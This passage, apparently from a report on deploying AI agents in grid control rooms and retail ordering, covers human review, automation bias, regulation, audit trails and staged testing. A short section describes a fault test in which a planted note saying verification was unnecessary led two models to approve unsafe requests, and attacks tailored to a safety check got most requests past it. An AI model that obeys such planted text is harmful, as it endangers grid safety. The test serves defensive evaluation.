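| Adjusting plants around a solver's schedule | Minutes | Supervision, with hard limits |
| Substation switching | Hours to prepare, none once the breaker moves | Approval |
| Furnace schedule | Until the batch goes in | Approval |
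| Grocery orders up to a fixed quantity | Hours, until the goods ship | Review on the same day |

If nobody answers a request for approval, the agent should not act, and the fallback controller should take over if action is necessary. A system that goes ahead unless someone objects within two minutes is operating under supervision rather than requiring approval, even if its screen has an "approve" button.

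### What an approval takes

The plan for the two-line grid left out N-1 security. A reviewer who saw only the agent's summary would approve the plan, and would be justified given what the summary contained. To catch the mistake, the reviewer needs independent information, in this case the separate outage calculation, and enough time to examine it. The reviewer also needs enough skill to find a cost of $6,000 an hour suspicious when similar days cost $9,000.

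Reviewers can find it hard to use their authority to reject a plan. Rejecting the plan costs $3,000 an hour, which appears in the accounts, while the blackout that rejecting it guards against usually wouldn't have happened anyway. A reviewer who has to justify rejections to a manager, but not approvals, will learn to approve. If the software requires a written reason, it should require one for both approvals and rejections, or for neither.

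Meeting some of these conditions doesn't make up for missing another. In August 2003, a FirstEnergy operator had independent information and time to act on it, but dismissed AEP's call.

### How people come to rely on automated advice

Psychologists studied this behaviour long before language models existed. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published two experiments in which 40 people used a simple flight simulation. In the first, participants steered, managed fuel and watched engine gauges, while an automatic system handled most gauge faults and occasionally missed one. Participants caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it kept changing. In the second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they did it very well in both conditions. Control-room staff also answer phones and write reports, so their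 situation is closer to the first experiment.

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested 80 students on a similar task, giving all of them accurate gauges. Participants responded correctly to 97% of a set of events without a computer aid, but to only 59% with an aid that failed to mention those events. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, participants followed it about two thirds of the time. The students had nothing at stake, but professional pilots made the same kinds of error in related work by the same group.

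A 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey more closely resembles work in a control room. Its 24 participants ran a simulated life-support system with a program that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. To verify a diagnosis, participants needed to open certain information, and the researchers recorded how much of it they opened. Most opened too little, and those who followed a false diagnosis had generally checked least. Participants who had seen the program fail during training checked more, but insufficient checking persisted.

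In later experiments with the same kind of simulation, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found that incomplete checking was only one cause of the error. Some participants looked at the contradicting information and discounted it, and others looked without taking it in. An audit log showing that a reviewer had the right screen open for 90 seconds therefore doesn't establish that they understood what was on it.

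People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Later work found that people caught many more rare targets if they could correct a hasty answer, so it may be worth giving people a short time to withdraw an approval before it takes effect.

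None of these experiments tested certified grid operators reviewing a language-model agent's recommendations. The effect could be worse with an agent because it can give a fluent reason for any recommendation, or milder because the operator can ask it questions. Until someone measures the effect, a company shouldn't assume its own staff are an exception.

### Two hundred recommendations in a shift

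Suppose an agent makes 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and one person has to approve them all. That leaves 480 / 200 = 2.4 minutes for each, with no breaks or interruptions. If one of the 200 is harmful and the reviewer catches 70% of such cases, the reviewer approves an average of 0.3 harmful recommendations per shift, or about one every three shifts. In a control room with three shifts a day, that is nearly one a day. A 70% catch rate is plausible because it matches the image search, where targets were twice as common as harmful recommendations are here.

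The obvious improvement is to send the reviewer only the unusual cases. With 20 cases per shift, each gets 24 minutes, and the catch rate might rise to 95%. But the reviewer never sees a harmful recommendation that the filter considers ordinary. If the filter selects a share *f* of the harmful ones, the number that pass per shift is

$$1 - 0.95f.$$

| Harmful cases that reach the reviewer | Harmful decisions that pass |
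|---|---|
| All | One in 20 shifts |
| 80% | One in about 4 shifts |
| 50% | One in about 2 shifts |
| 10%, as with a random choice of 20 | Nine in 10 shifts |

The filter has to find at least 74% of the harmful cases, or the company would do better with the hurried reviewer. The company could easily overlook a filter that falls short, because the reviewer would still catch 95% of the harmful decisions they saw. That record would look excellent even if most harmful decisions never reached them.

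Having people review only unusual recommendations assumes that harmful ones look unusual. Some do, such as an order ten times the normal size, but a plan that omits N-1 security can look good on an ordinary day. Rabanser and colleagues found that, for most models, the agent's own confidence is also a poor filter. It makes more sense to select cases for review using facts that other software can measure, such as a line close to its limit, two data sources that disagree, or demand outside the range of the past two years.

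The company also has to find out what the filter misses. Reviewing a random sample of the ordinary cases gives an unbiased estimate, but it is slow. If the filter misses one harmful case every five shifts, or one per 900 ordinary cases, a reviewer who samples ten per shift would need about a month to find one. Planting known bad recommendations is quicker. Airport security software similarly adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted cases, their true rate for that kind of case is probably between 61% and 79%. The gateway has to block any planted case that someone approves, and the method only measures how well reviewers catch the kinds of errors that were planted.

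If a reviewer catches 70% of the dispatch agent's 10.5 harmful decisions a year, about three still get through. If an automatic check that catches 99% runs first, and the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the check's, about one gets through every 32 years. But a reviewer who sees a green "check passed" label will probably look less closely, and so be more likely to miss the harmful decisions that the check missed.

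### Taking over after months without practice

Supervision assumes that the person can do the job when the agent can't. Casner and colleagues tested this in 2014 with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation the pilots could use. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. A grid operator might likewise remember how to open a breaker but be slower to work out which one to open.

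In the process-control experiments by Manzey and colleagues, participants had trouble returning to manual work after only hours of using the most highly automated aid. The best-known evidence about modern AI comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI aid, and in 22.4% of those they did without the aid afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

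The task force on the 2003 blackout had already recommended training for part of this problem, so that operators, IT staff and supervisors could "recognize and respond to abnormal automation system activity", as cited by FERC, the US federal energy regulator. NERC's *PER-005-2* requires grid operators to list their company's real-time reliability tasks and train people for them systematically. When an agent takes over one of these tasks, the task should stay in the training for as long as people are the fallback, though a company may be tempted to drop it. Staff should regularly do the task without the agent, on live work or in a simulator. Any calculation of what the agent saves should include the hours this takes.

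### A second barrier or a formality?

A person reviewing an agent's actions can know things that appear in none of its data, and so can catch errors that the agent and its automatic check share. A person can also see that the request itself was a mistake. Stiasny and colleagues support human approval, as does the guidance from CISA and its partners. Frequent approval is possible, since CAISO's operators already review dispatch every few minutes.

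Sceptics answer that speed turns approval into a formality. An agent that needs 30 seconds per decision, like the one that scheduled car charging, could make 960 in an eight-hour shift, leaving the reviewer 30 seconds for each. Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He adds that the requirement can make a flawed system look acceptable. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they had little control over.

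The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. The experiments support the sceptics where one person handles a long stream of mostly correct advice alongside other work. They are much weaker evidence about an engineer who spends half an hour on a switching sequence with the work permit beside it. The approval rate doesn't show whether review works in a given post, because a reviewer who has accepted 5,000 recommendations in a row may have an excellent agent or may have stopped reading. A company can find out which by planting errors and measuring how many the reviewer catches. It should count approval as a barrier only at that measured catch rate, and not count it at all without a measurement.

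### Who answers for a grid in North America

Transmission operators remain responsible for the grid when they use AI agents. NERC's reliability standard *TOP-001-6* requires each operator to keep its area reliable through its own actions or by issuing operating instructions. NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, so a company would have trouble arguing that a message an agent sends on its own qualifies.

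NERC's *PER-003-2* requires that certified operators fill the positions that carry out real-time reliability tasks. People without a certificate must work under the direct supervision of a certified operator at that position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for the tasks. The standard is about people, but it suggests that an agent could sensibly be treated like an uncertified worker, with the operator at the desk answerable for what it does. This would limit how much the agent can do, because nobody can directly supervise hundreds of decisions an hour.

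NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024, but white papers don't create duties, so the standards still determine who is answerable. In August 2026, NERC and the grid operators MISO and PJM became founding members of SAFERai.power, an initiative of the research institute EPRI, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. EPRI (2026) promises a risk framework with autonomy levels and guardrails, templates for evidence from suppliers and users, and an open-source assessment tool. These are still plans, but they would fill a real gap.

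Software updates expose another gap. NERC's standard CIP-010 requires utilities to record a baseline of their important systems and control changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a supplier can change how a tool behaves by updating its model, without changing that baseline. The certified operator would then answer for an agent that behaves differently from the one they trained with. HSI's *AI in the Control Room* also notes that the CIP standards were not written for frequently updated AI. Both companies sell services to utilities, but the point is easy to verify. A contract requiring notice before each model update would largely solve the problem.

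### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It isn't clear whether a dispatch agent counts. The Act's preamble describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. An agent that only looks for a cheaper plan might fall outside that description. But the Act's definition of a safety component also covers one whose failure endangers people or property, and a dispatch agent's failure could do that. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that its agent is exempt because its stated goal is to save money.

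For high-risk systems, the Act requires the supplier to design the software so that people can understand its limits, override its output and bring it to a safe stop. These people are also meant to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. These rules cover skill and authority well, but they set no minimum time per decision and no share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a company could comply on paper with a reviewer who has 30 seconds for each case.

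These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Most purchasing agents fall outside the high-risk list, but a factory agent that assigns tasks to individual workers according to their behaviour may fall under its employment heading.

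### Inventories and audit trails

Regulators need to know which AI systems utilities use before they can judge how those systems are overseen. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and to disclose their AI policies, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission will compare those policies with commonly accepted frameworks. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that utilities must report twice a year and that the commission will use the results to decide what rules it needs.

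The order defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. A demand forecast and an agent with write access would both count. A count of systems is therefore of little use unless the inventory also states what each one can change and who can stop it. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel have petitioned for something closer to this, with details of each system that include its level of human oversight.

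A list of systems doesn't explain a particular decision. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) quotes an expert who believes most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's judgement, not a survey, but such reconstruction is technically difficult. Dvorackova (2026) explains in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* that an AI system's behaviour depends on a model that can give different answers to the same input, and on data, settings and policies that change. Running the agent again after an incident may therefore produce a different decision.

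The company has to save the evidence when the agent acts. For each decision, it should keep the model version and instructions, the data with their timestamps, every tool call and its result, and the command that left the gateway. It should also keep what the reviewer saw, how long they had to review it, and what they decided. These records cover what the agent read and did. Finding out why it acted is harder, because the agent's own explanation can be wrong. Investigators need a saved copy of the case to test the agent on, and should run each test several times because its answers can vary.

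Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, points out that under EU law the organisation that has to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs. A grid operator might have a record of the command, while its software supplier has the instructions and a third company has the model. The operator has to secure access to all three in its contracts, because it will have little bargaining power after a blackout.

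### When an agent orders too much

If a shop's agent orders 2,000 cartons instead of 200 and the supplier ships them, the shop will usually have to pay. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed its terms. South Africa's Electronic Communications and Transactions Act similarly treats a message from an automatic system as the user's own, unless someone proves that the system did not properly execute its programming. That exception made sense for conventional software, but it is unclear how it applies to a language model, because nobody programmed the agent to order either 200 cartons or 2,000.

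The shop could argue that the order was an obvious mistake. Courts in many countries may release a buyer if the seller knew about the error, but if the seller also uses software, it isn't clear whose knowledge counts. Singapore's highest court faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs traded at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, found no reason to void the contracts, and held the exchange liable for reversing them. The court could reason this way because the programs did exactly what their code specified. With a language-model agent, what the developer knew is weak evidence about a particular order.

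Recovering the money from the agent's supplier may be just as hard. Redelinghuys, in *Can you prove what your AI agent did?*, mentions suppliers whose terms exclude autonomous behaviour. He argues that a dispute will depend on evidence of what triggered the action, whose credentials the agent used and whether it stayed within its authority. He works for a security company that sells to this market, but a shop without those records would struggle to show whether the agent, the shop's staff or a false stock record caused the order.

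A limit set only in the shop's internal rules may not help, because the supplier can generally rely on an order that looks authorised. The shop should therefore enforce the limit in its gateway and add a clause to the supply contract making any order above, say, 500 cartons invalid until a named person confirms it. A right to cancel within a few hours would make same-day review worthwhile. Suppliers may charge for these terms, since they would bear part of the risk from an agent they didn't choose.

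## Testing the agent and releasing it in stages

Supply contracts settle who pays for a bad order, but the company still needs to know how often its agent would place one. It can learn a lot before the agent controls real stock or equipment by starting with tests in which mistakes do no harm. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories tested AI voltage controls in similar stages, first in simulation, then in a laboratory with real grid hardware, and then at two sites in Lubbock, Texas, according to Sandia's *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady*.

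| Stage | Can reveal | Can't reveal | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeated runs of identical cases | Run-to-run variation, clumsy use of tools | Errors that every run shares | No run is harmful and the spread stays within a set range | A run is harmful: change the agent and start again |
| 2. Simulated ordinary days | Errors that build up over weeks | Anything the simulator leaves out | The agent does at least as well as the method it would replace | It does worse: return to stage 1 with a new design |
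| 3. Replay of past disturbances | Behaviour in rare conditions that really occurred | Disturbances of a new kind | The agent acts safely or calls a person every time | It carries on as if nothing had happened |
| 4. Deliberate faults in data and tools | Whether the agent, its checks and its hard limits catch them | Faults nobody thought of | Nothing harmful gets past the hard limits | Something does: fix it and repeat stages 1 to 4 |
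| 5. Shadow mode | Late, missing or strange live data | Effects of the agent's own actions | The record meets the reliability target | Live data differ from the simulated data: correct the simulator |
| 6. Limited live action | Effects on stock, power flows, suppliers and staff | Effects at full scale, most rare events | The agent beats a comparison group | A stop condition occurs: return to shadow mode |
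| 7. Wider action | Effects of scale | Events that haven't happened yet | Each extension passes its own trial | Conditions leave the tested range, or the model changes |

Whoever runs the tests should set the conditions in the last two columns before each stage begins, as with the definition of a harmful decision.

### Repeated runs and simulated days

Repeated runs show how much of a good result was luck. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) gave each of six models the same task ten times. The agent had to rank ten possible short circuits on a simulated grid, simulate the worst three and test countermeasures. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in all ten runs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, Haiku 4.5 in seven and a small Qwen model in none. Haiku and Qwen failed mainly because they couldn't operate the simulation program, not because they misjudged the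 short circuits. Even a model that succeeds in all ten runs could have a failure rate of 26%.

Repeating a test doesn't reveal a mistake that all the runs share. The second-worst fault had a true severity score of 0.053, and all five models that completed the task estimated it too low, between 0.034 and 0.045. They worked from the same store of past cases, which may be why their errors went the same way. The tester therefore needs the right answer from a separate calculation.

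A simulation should also include the simplest method that could do the job. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) asked agents which pairs of simultaneous outages would do the most damage on a 39-node network. An agent could calculate the effect of only 80 of the 1,035 pairs before reporting the 20 worst. A hidden program scored the report and gave credit only for pairs that the agent had calculated.

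| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs found and reported |
|---|---|
| Script that tries the most heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

GPT-5.5 could have matched the script, because the script's ranking was one of the six tools that every agent could call. GPT-5.5's results varied more across the eight versions of the network, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points compared with 2 for the script. Command-R calculated 13% of the worst pairs but submitted a report in only one of the eight cases. None of the models tried to reduce the overloads by adjusting power plants, although they could have.

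Anyone who copies this test should adjust its false-safe rate, which is the share of dangerous pairs missing from the agent's supported report. Mylonas and colleagues count 52 pairs as dangerous, but the report has room for only 20, so even a perfect agent would have a false-safe rate of 62%.

On small, self-contained problems, agents do far better. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) contains 41 kinds of task, from relay settings to battery schedules. A program checks each answer by recalculating the physics and ignores the agent's explanation. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 gave feasible answers to 40 of the 41 published cases and to all 41 newly generated ones. The benchmark is more useful for ruling out weak agents, such as one that reported a fault current a thousand times too small, than for comparing the strongest, which scored close to the maximum.

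In *PowerBench* (2026), frontier models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled with questions about several. Many of the failures came after the agent had retrieved the data it needed, so giving agents more data won't necessarily fix these errors.

### Learning to Run a Power Network

Controllers trained by reinforcement learning have a longer history of such tests. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions, which the French grid operator RTE launched in 2019. RTE also published the simulator, Grid2Op. A controller receives the state of the grid every five simulated minutes and can switch lines, rearrange substations or change power plants' output. The run ends when customers lose power.

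*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 round of a competition to run a simulated power grid. The organisers scored each entry on 24 simulated weeks that entrants had not seen. Doing nothing earned 0 points, keeping the grid running all week earned 80, and lower operating costs could add up to 20 more. The winner averaged 59.26 in the contest where an opponent kept disconnecting lines, and 51.06 in the one where the share of renewable power was unknown in advance. Second place in the renewables contest went to a simple program that tried 200 fixed actions in the simulator. One team had tuned its entry on the practice weeks and scored about ten points lower on the unseen ones, so a company should also keep some test cases that its developers never see.

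Scores have risen since, although on different networks and tasks. At its best, a controller in *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) survived an average of 7,486 out of 8,064 steps, or about 26 days out of 28. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), simplified copies of a trained controller completed 59 of 100 three-week runs, compared with 37 for the original. A controller can take risks and still survive, because Grid2Op tolerates short overloads. The simplified copies scored high but at times reduced the safety margin. In *RL2Grid* (2025), Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues worked with grid operators on a successor that includes versions of its tasks with explicit safety limits.

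None of these controllers is a language-model agent. But Grid2Op is open to any program, so a company could test its agent on the same simulated weeks and compare it with the 200-action program.

### When the simulator shares the agent's assumptions

A simulator can't reveal an agent's mistake if the simulator's designers made the same one. For example, a reordering agent that assumes deliveries take nine days will pass in a simulator where they always take nine days. If real deliveries took 12 days, the agent would leave the shelves empty before almost every delivery.

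Trashchenkov found an error of this kind in his own benchmark. In one task, agents had to locate a fault on a line from indicator readings and customers' complaints. Three agents named the same section, which fitted all the evidence, but the marking program rejected their answer because it had misplaced the indicators' response by one node. The program's self-check had passed because the reference solution used the same faulty function. Trashchenkov recommends treating a failure by every agent as a sign that the test may be wrong, then checking by hand, since the agents may instead share a weakness.

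The better design uses two separate models. Xia built one model of the true grid and another from the operator's records, and gave the agent only the second. Actual loads differed from the forecasts by about 30%, and some records contained deliberate errors. A retailer can do the same by drawing demand and delivery times from raw sales and delivery logs instead of the forecasts its agent uses.

### Past disturbances and deliberate faults

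Replaying a famous event is a less reliable test for language models, because their training data probably includes accounts of it. An agent that sees Ohio line names and the date 14 August 2003 may recall which line failed next. Testers should change the names, dates and numbers, then confirm that the altered case still has a safe solution. Trashchenkov's benchmark generates its hidden cases in roughly this way from a private random seed.

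The recorded data are also valid only until the agent does something different from what people did that day. If it cuts load at 15:10, the flows recorded at 15:15 no longer apply, and a simulator has to calculate what follows. The same is true if the agent responds to a recorded port strike by ordering from a different supplier than people did.

Fault tests should include false text as well as false numbers. Xia had three Claude models decide whether to approve extra solar output while an attacker falsified the readings. On their own, the models usually compared the estimate with independent meters, and none of the 174 unsafe requests led to a violation. But when Xia added a note that verification was unnecessary, two of the models approved three unsafe requests in full. The models' caution also held back safe output, since they released only 68% to 76% of what would have been safe.

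A safeguard that works against one set of faults may fail against another. Xia's independent check let through about 3% of unsafe requests in the original attack. Attacks designed for that check got 87% through by exploiting an assumption about how much power the solar units were already producing. After a correction, 20% still got through. A company should therefore ask someone who knows the finished safeguards to try to defeat them.

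US laboratories are building places for such tests. Idaho National Laboratory launched Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR) to find and reduce the risks of AI in grid management (Huffman, *TAIGR*, 2025). The Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory opened Mjölnir, a testbed where companies can upload a model and attack it (U.S. Department of Energy, *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed*, 2026).

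Its extension, Stormbreaker, is closer to the testing an agent needs. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods. Testers can change one component at a time, such as the instructions or a tool, and measure the effect, or they can make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. The second method is valuable because it shows where to limit the agent's permissions. The announcement gives no results.

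Pacific Northwest National Laboratory plans to develop AI tools with Amazon Web Services and test them in its own operations centre, AZoM reports, but the announcement includes no results. The tools combine language models with explicit rules, including the physics of the grid, and are meant to help operators during wildfires, hurricanes and attacks. Testing in a realistic control room could show how operators use an agent under pressure, which a benchmark can't.

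### What shadow mode hides

In shadow mode, the agent receives live data, with its delays and gaps, but can't act. Planners shouldn't see the agent's proposals before making their own decisions, or the two won't be independent. When the proposals and decisions differ, someone has to work out which was better.

In shadow mode, the next day's data reflect what the planner did, so errors that would add up in live operation can look small. Suppose an agent fails to count goods already on their way and proposes 50 extra cartons every day for a week. In shadow mode, each proposal looks like an error of only 50, because the planner's orders keep the stock normal. In live operation, the shop would have 350 extra cartons on order by the end of the week. The five battery agents that destabilised a grid would also have looked sensible in shadow mode, since each would have proposed 50 MW against a real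 shortage of 100 MW.

Sales data also don't record demand that exceeded stock. If the planner ordered 200 cartons and sold them all, nobody knows whether the 260 the agent proposed would have sold.

A partial remedy is to give the agent its own simulated stock. Real demand reduces that stock each day and the agent's orders refill it, so its errors can accumulate without harming anyone. The simulation still leaves out how suppliers, customers and other companies' agents would respond, which can be observed only when the agent places real orders.

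### Randomised trials and spillover

To measure an agent's effect, a company can choose at random which products, shops or warehouses the agent handles and compare them with the rest. Comparing sales before and after the company introduces the agent can't separate the agent's effect from seasonal changes. The randomized comparison is fair only if the agent's work on one group doesn't affect the other, and in a supply chain it often does.

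Take two brands of milk that each sell 100 cartons a day. The agent orders brand A and keeps it better stocked, so A sells 110. The ten extra buyers would otherwise have bought brand B, which now sells 90. The measured gain is

$$\underbrace{(110-100)}_{\text{effect on A}} - \underbrace{(90-100)}_{\text{spillover on B}} = 20 \text{ cartons}.$$

The agent appears to sell 22% more than the old method, but the shop still sells 200 cartons in total. If the company lets the agent order both brands, the gain disappears.

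Scarce supply also makes the agent look better than it is. If the agent orders early during a shortage, its shops get the last cases in the warehouse and the comparison shops run out. Spillover can also make an agent look worse than it is. If the agent keeps pasta well stocked, that helps sell the sauce in the comparison group. Planners with fewer products to manage may also do a better job on the comparison products they still handle.

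The usual solution is to randomise larger units, such as whole product categories, shops, or warehouses together with the shops they supply. This leaves fewer independent observations. If a shop has *m* items and their results have a correlation of ρ, the number of items has to be divided by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 50 items in each of 40 shops and a correlation of 0.05 between items in the same shop, the 2,000 items give the company only as much information as about 580 unrelated ones.

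A company with enough shops can measure the spillover by giving the agent no categories in a third of the shops, half the categories in another third, and all of them in the rest. The company can estimate the spillover within a shop by comparing untreated categories in the half-treated shops with the same categories in the untreated shops. The difference between fully treated and untreated shops is the best estimate of what a full release would achieve, provided the shops don't compete for customers or stock.

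If there are only a few warehouses, each can alternate between the agent and the old method every few weeks. Stock ordered under one method is still on the shelves when the other takes over, so the analysis has to leave out data from at least one lead time after each switch.

### When the supplier updates the model

All this evidence applies only to the version of the system that produced it. A company whose software requests "the latest version" may not notice an update, so its software should request an exact version instead.

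The software around the model matters just as much. Trashchenkov ran four models in two agent programs, and all four did worse in the second. GLM-4.6's average score fell from 0.78 out of 1 to 0.44. These results come from single runs, and the second program was built for editing code, but the gap is large enough to justify retesting after changes to tools or instructions too.

Testers should run the old and new versions of the agent on the same saved cases, because the cases where only one version fails show what has changed. The average score can stay the same even if the new version introduces failures, because it may also fix as many old ones.

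### A release plan for an agent that reorders stock

A hypothetical chain with 120 shops wants an agent to reorder 50 packaged groceries that make up complete categories. The agent decides once a day on each item in each shop, or 6,000 times a day in total. The chain calls an order harmful if it would lose more than $500 through waste or missed sales, and accepts at most one harmful order in 10,000 from the agent. A gateway caps each order and the total, and the reorder formula is the fallback. The numbers are illustrative.

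| Stage | Size | Condition for moving on | After a model change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | 200 saved cases, ten runs each | No harmful order, and in 95% of cases the ten orders lie within 10% of each other | Repeat in full |
| Simulated days | 20 shops for a year, 365,000 decisions | Costs no higher than the formula's | Repeat in full |
| Past disruptions | 20 events, five altered versions of each | Safe orders or a call to a planner in all 100 | Repeat in full |
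| Deliberate faults | Ten kinds, 30 cases each | No harmful order leaves the gateway | Repeat in full, with some new faults |
| Shadow mode | 120 shops for eight weeks, 336,000 decisions | At most 20 harmful orders | Two weeks beside the old version |
| Limited live action | Ten shops for four weeks, then a 12-week trial in the other 110 | Lower costs than the comparison shops | Ten shops for two weeks |
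| Wider action | All but 12 shops | Reviewed every three months | Extend again after the ten shops pass |

The fault test is less thorough than its 300 cases suggest. If none of 30 faults of one kind gets through, the chain can conclude only that fewer than about 10% of such faults would. In shadow mode, a count of 20 harmful orders keeps the upper limit on the rate of harmful orders below one in 10,000 only if the errors are unrelated. A single misread email about a delivery date could produce 120 harmful orders in one morning, so the chain also counts how many separate causes the harmful orders had.

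For the 12-week trial, the chain matches the 110 shops in 55 pairs with similar sales and tosses a coin in each pair to decide which shop gets the agent. The main result is the cost of waste and missed sales as a percentage of revenue. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

pairs, where *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between paired shops. With *s* = 2.5 percentage points and δ = 1, that is 49 pairs. The first three weeks don't count, since the shelves still hold stock ordered by the formula. The warehouse reserves a fixed share of scarce goods for each group, and no pair consists of neighbouring shops.

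The chain switches the agent off, and the formula takes over the same day, if any of the following happens:

- an order above the cap gets past the gateway
- one cause leads to more than five harmful orders
- the agent's shops have empty shelves at a rate two percentage points above the comparison shops for three days
- the gateway rejects more than 1% of a day's orders
- the supplier changes the model without notice

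If a disruption such as a port strike has also made the formula unreliable, planners take over instead, starting with the fastest-selling items. They also review open orders.

Staff check these conditions every day but judge the benefit only once, at the end. If they tested for a benefit at five points during the trial and stopped at the first good result, a useless agent would have about a 14% chance of passing instead of 5%. Afterwards, the chain can check whether the gain lasts by comparing results with the 12 shops that stay on the formula.

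The retest after a model change takes about five weeks. If a new version has a 2% chance of mishandling each of the 200 saved cases, running each case once has a 98% chance of producing at least one failure. A version whose rate of harmful orders has risen from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 would usually pass that test, but two weeks in shadow mode would turn up about 84 harmful orders instead of eight. If the supplier withdraws the old version before the new one has passed, the formula places the orders in the meantime.

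## What pilots in power grids have shown

None of the grid pilots below has as full a record as that release plan would produce. Most test language models on reading and preparation, and leave the decision to a person. The pilots can be compared on six points: whether the software could only read or also write, what was measured, against what baseline, by whom, for how long, and whether errors were reported. A figure such as "500 requests in eight minutes" covers only one of these points.

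### California's outage requests

The most detailed account concerns CAISO, which runs the grid for about 80% of California and coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Owners of power plants and lines send it requests to take equipment out of service. At about six every evening, staff read the outages planned for the next day, look for keywords and calculate how losing a line or transformer would affect supply, according to GovTech's *AI Gets Plugged Into Managing California's Electric Grid*. In CAISO's own description of the project, *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan compare this work to airport security, because staff have to verify every entry and a single error can have serious consequences.

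In July 2025, CAISO and the software company OATI announced a pilot of Genie, an assistant that helps review requests to take power plants and transmission lines out of service. Its suggestions are only advisory. Headlines such as Slashdot's *California Set To Become First US State To Manage Power Outages* made the pilot sound bigger than it was, since Genie does not deal with blackouts in people's homes.

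According to Latitude Media, OATI began by meeting more than 200 CAISO staff to trace how they work. It then trained its models on past outages, operating procedures and CAISO's own dictionary of terms, and wrote artificial test cases. By July 2025, operators were testing four agents one at a time. One agent picks out keywords from requests and free-text notes and flags discrepancies, and another searches for similar past outages.

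Testing agents separately makes it easier to trace a wrong result but doesn't reveal errors that one agent passes to the next. If the keyword agent overlooks a note that a parallel line is also out, the nightly summary may omit that outage.

The first measure of success was the time operators spend on reviews. In mid-2025, CAISO was still working out how long a review took without Genie, so the pilot started without a baseline. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan mention performance targets but don't say what they are.

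### Eight minutes a night

Genie was in production by mid-2026, according to an OATI executive's summary of a conference talk by CAISO's Gopakumar Gopinathan. The executive reports that CAISO's western reliability area receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 new transmission requests a day, and that about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Reviewing each day of outages takes analysts around 40 hours in total. Each night, before the reviewers start work, Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes.

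OATI lists four kinds of agent:

- A workflow agent writes the nightly report, which flags anomalies and adds context.
- An advisor agent answers questions about procedures and past outages, and cites its sources.
- A recon agent monitors critical outages and alerts staff when conditions change.
- "Autonomous" agents combine these functions, and start when an event or the coordinating program triggers them.

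The name of the last group overstates what its agents do. They start on their own, as software at VDE's level 3 does, but they only analyse, monitor and advise. Reviewers keep the final authority and, according to OATI, can always see the evidence behind a recommendation.

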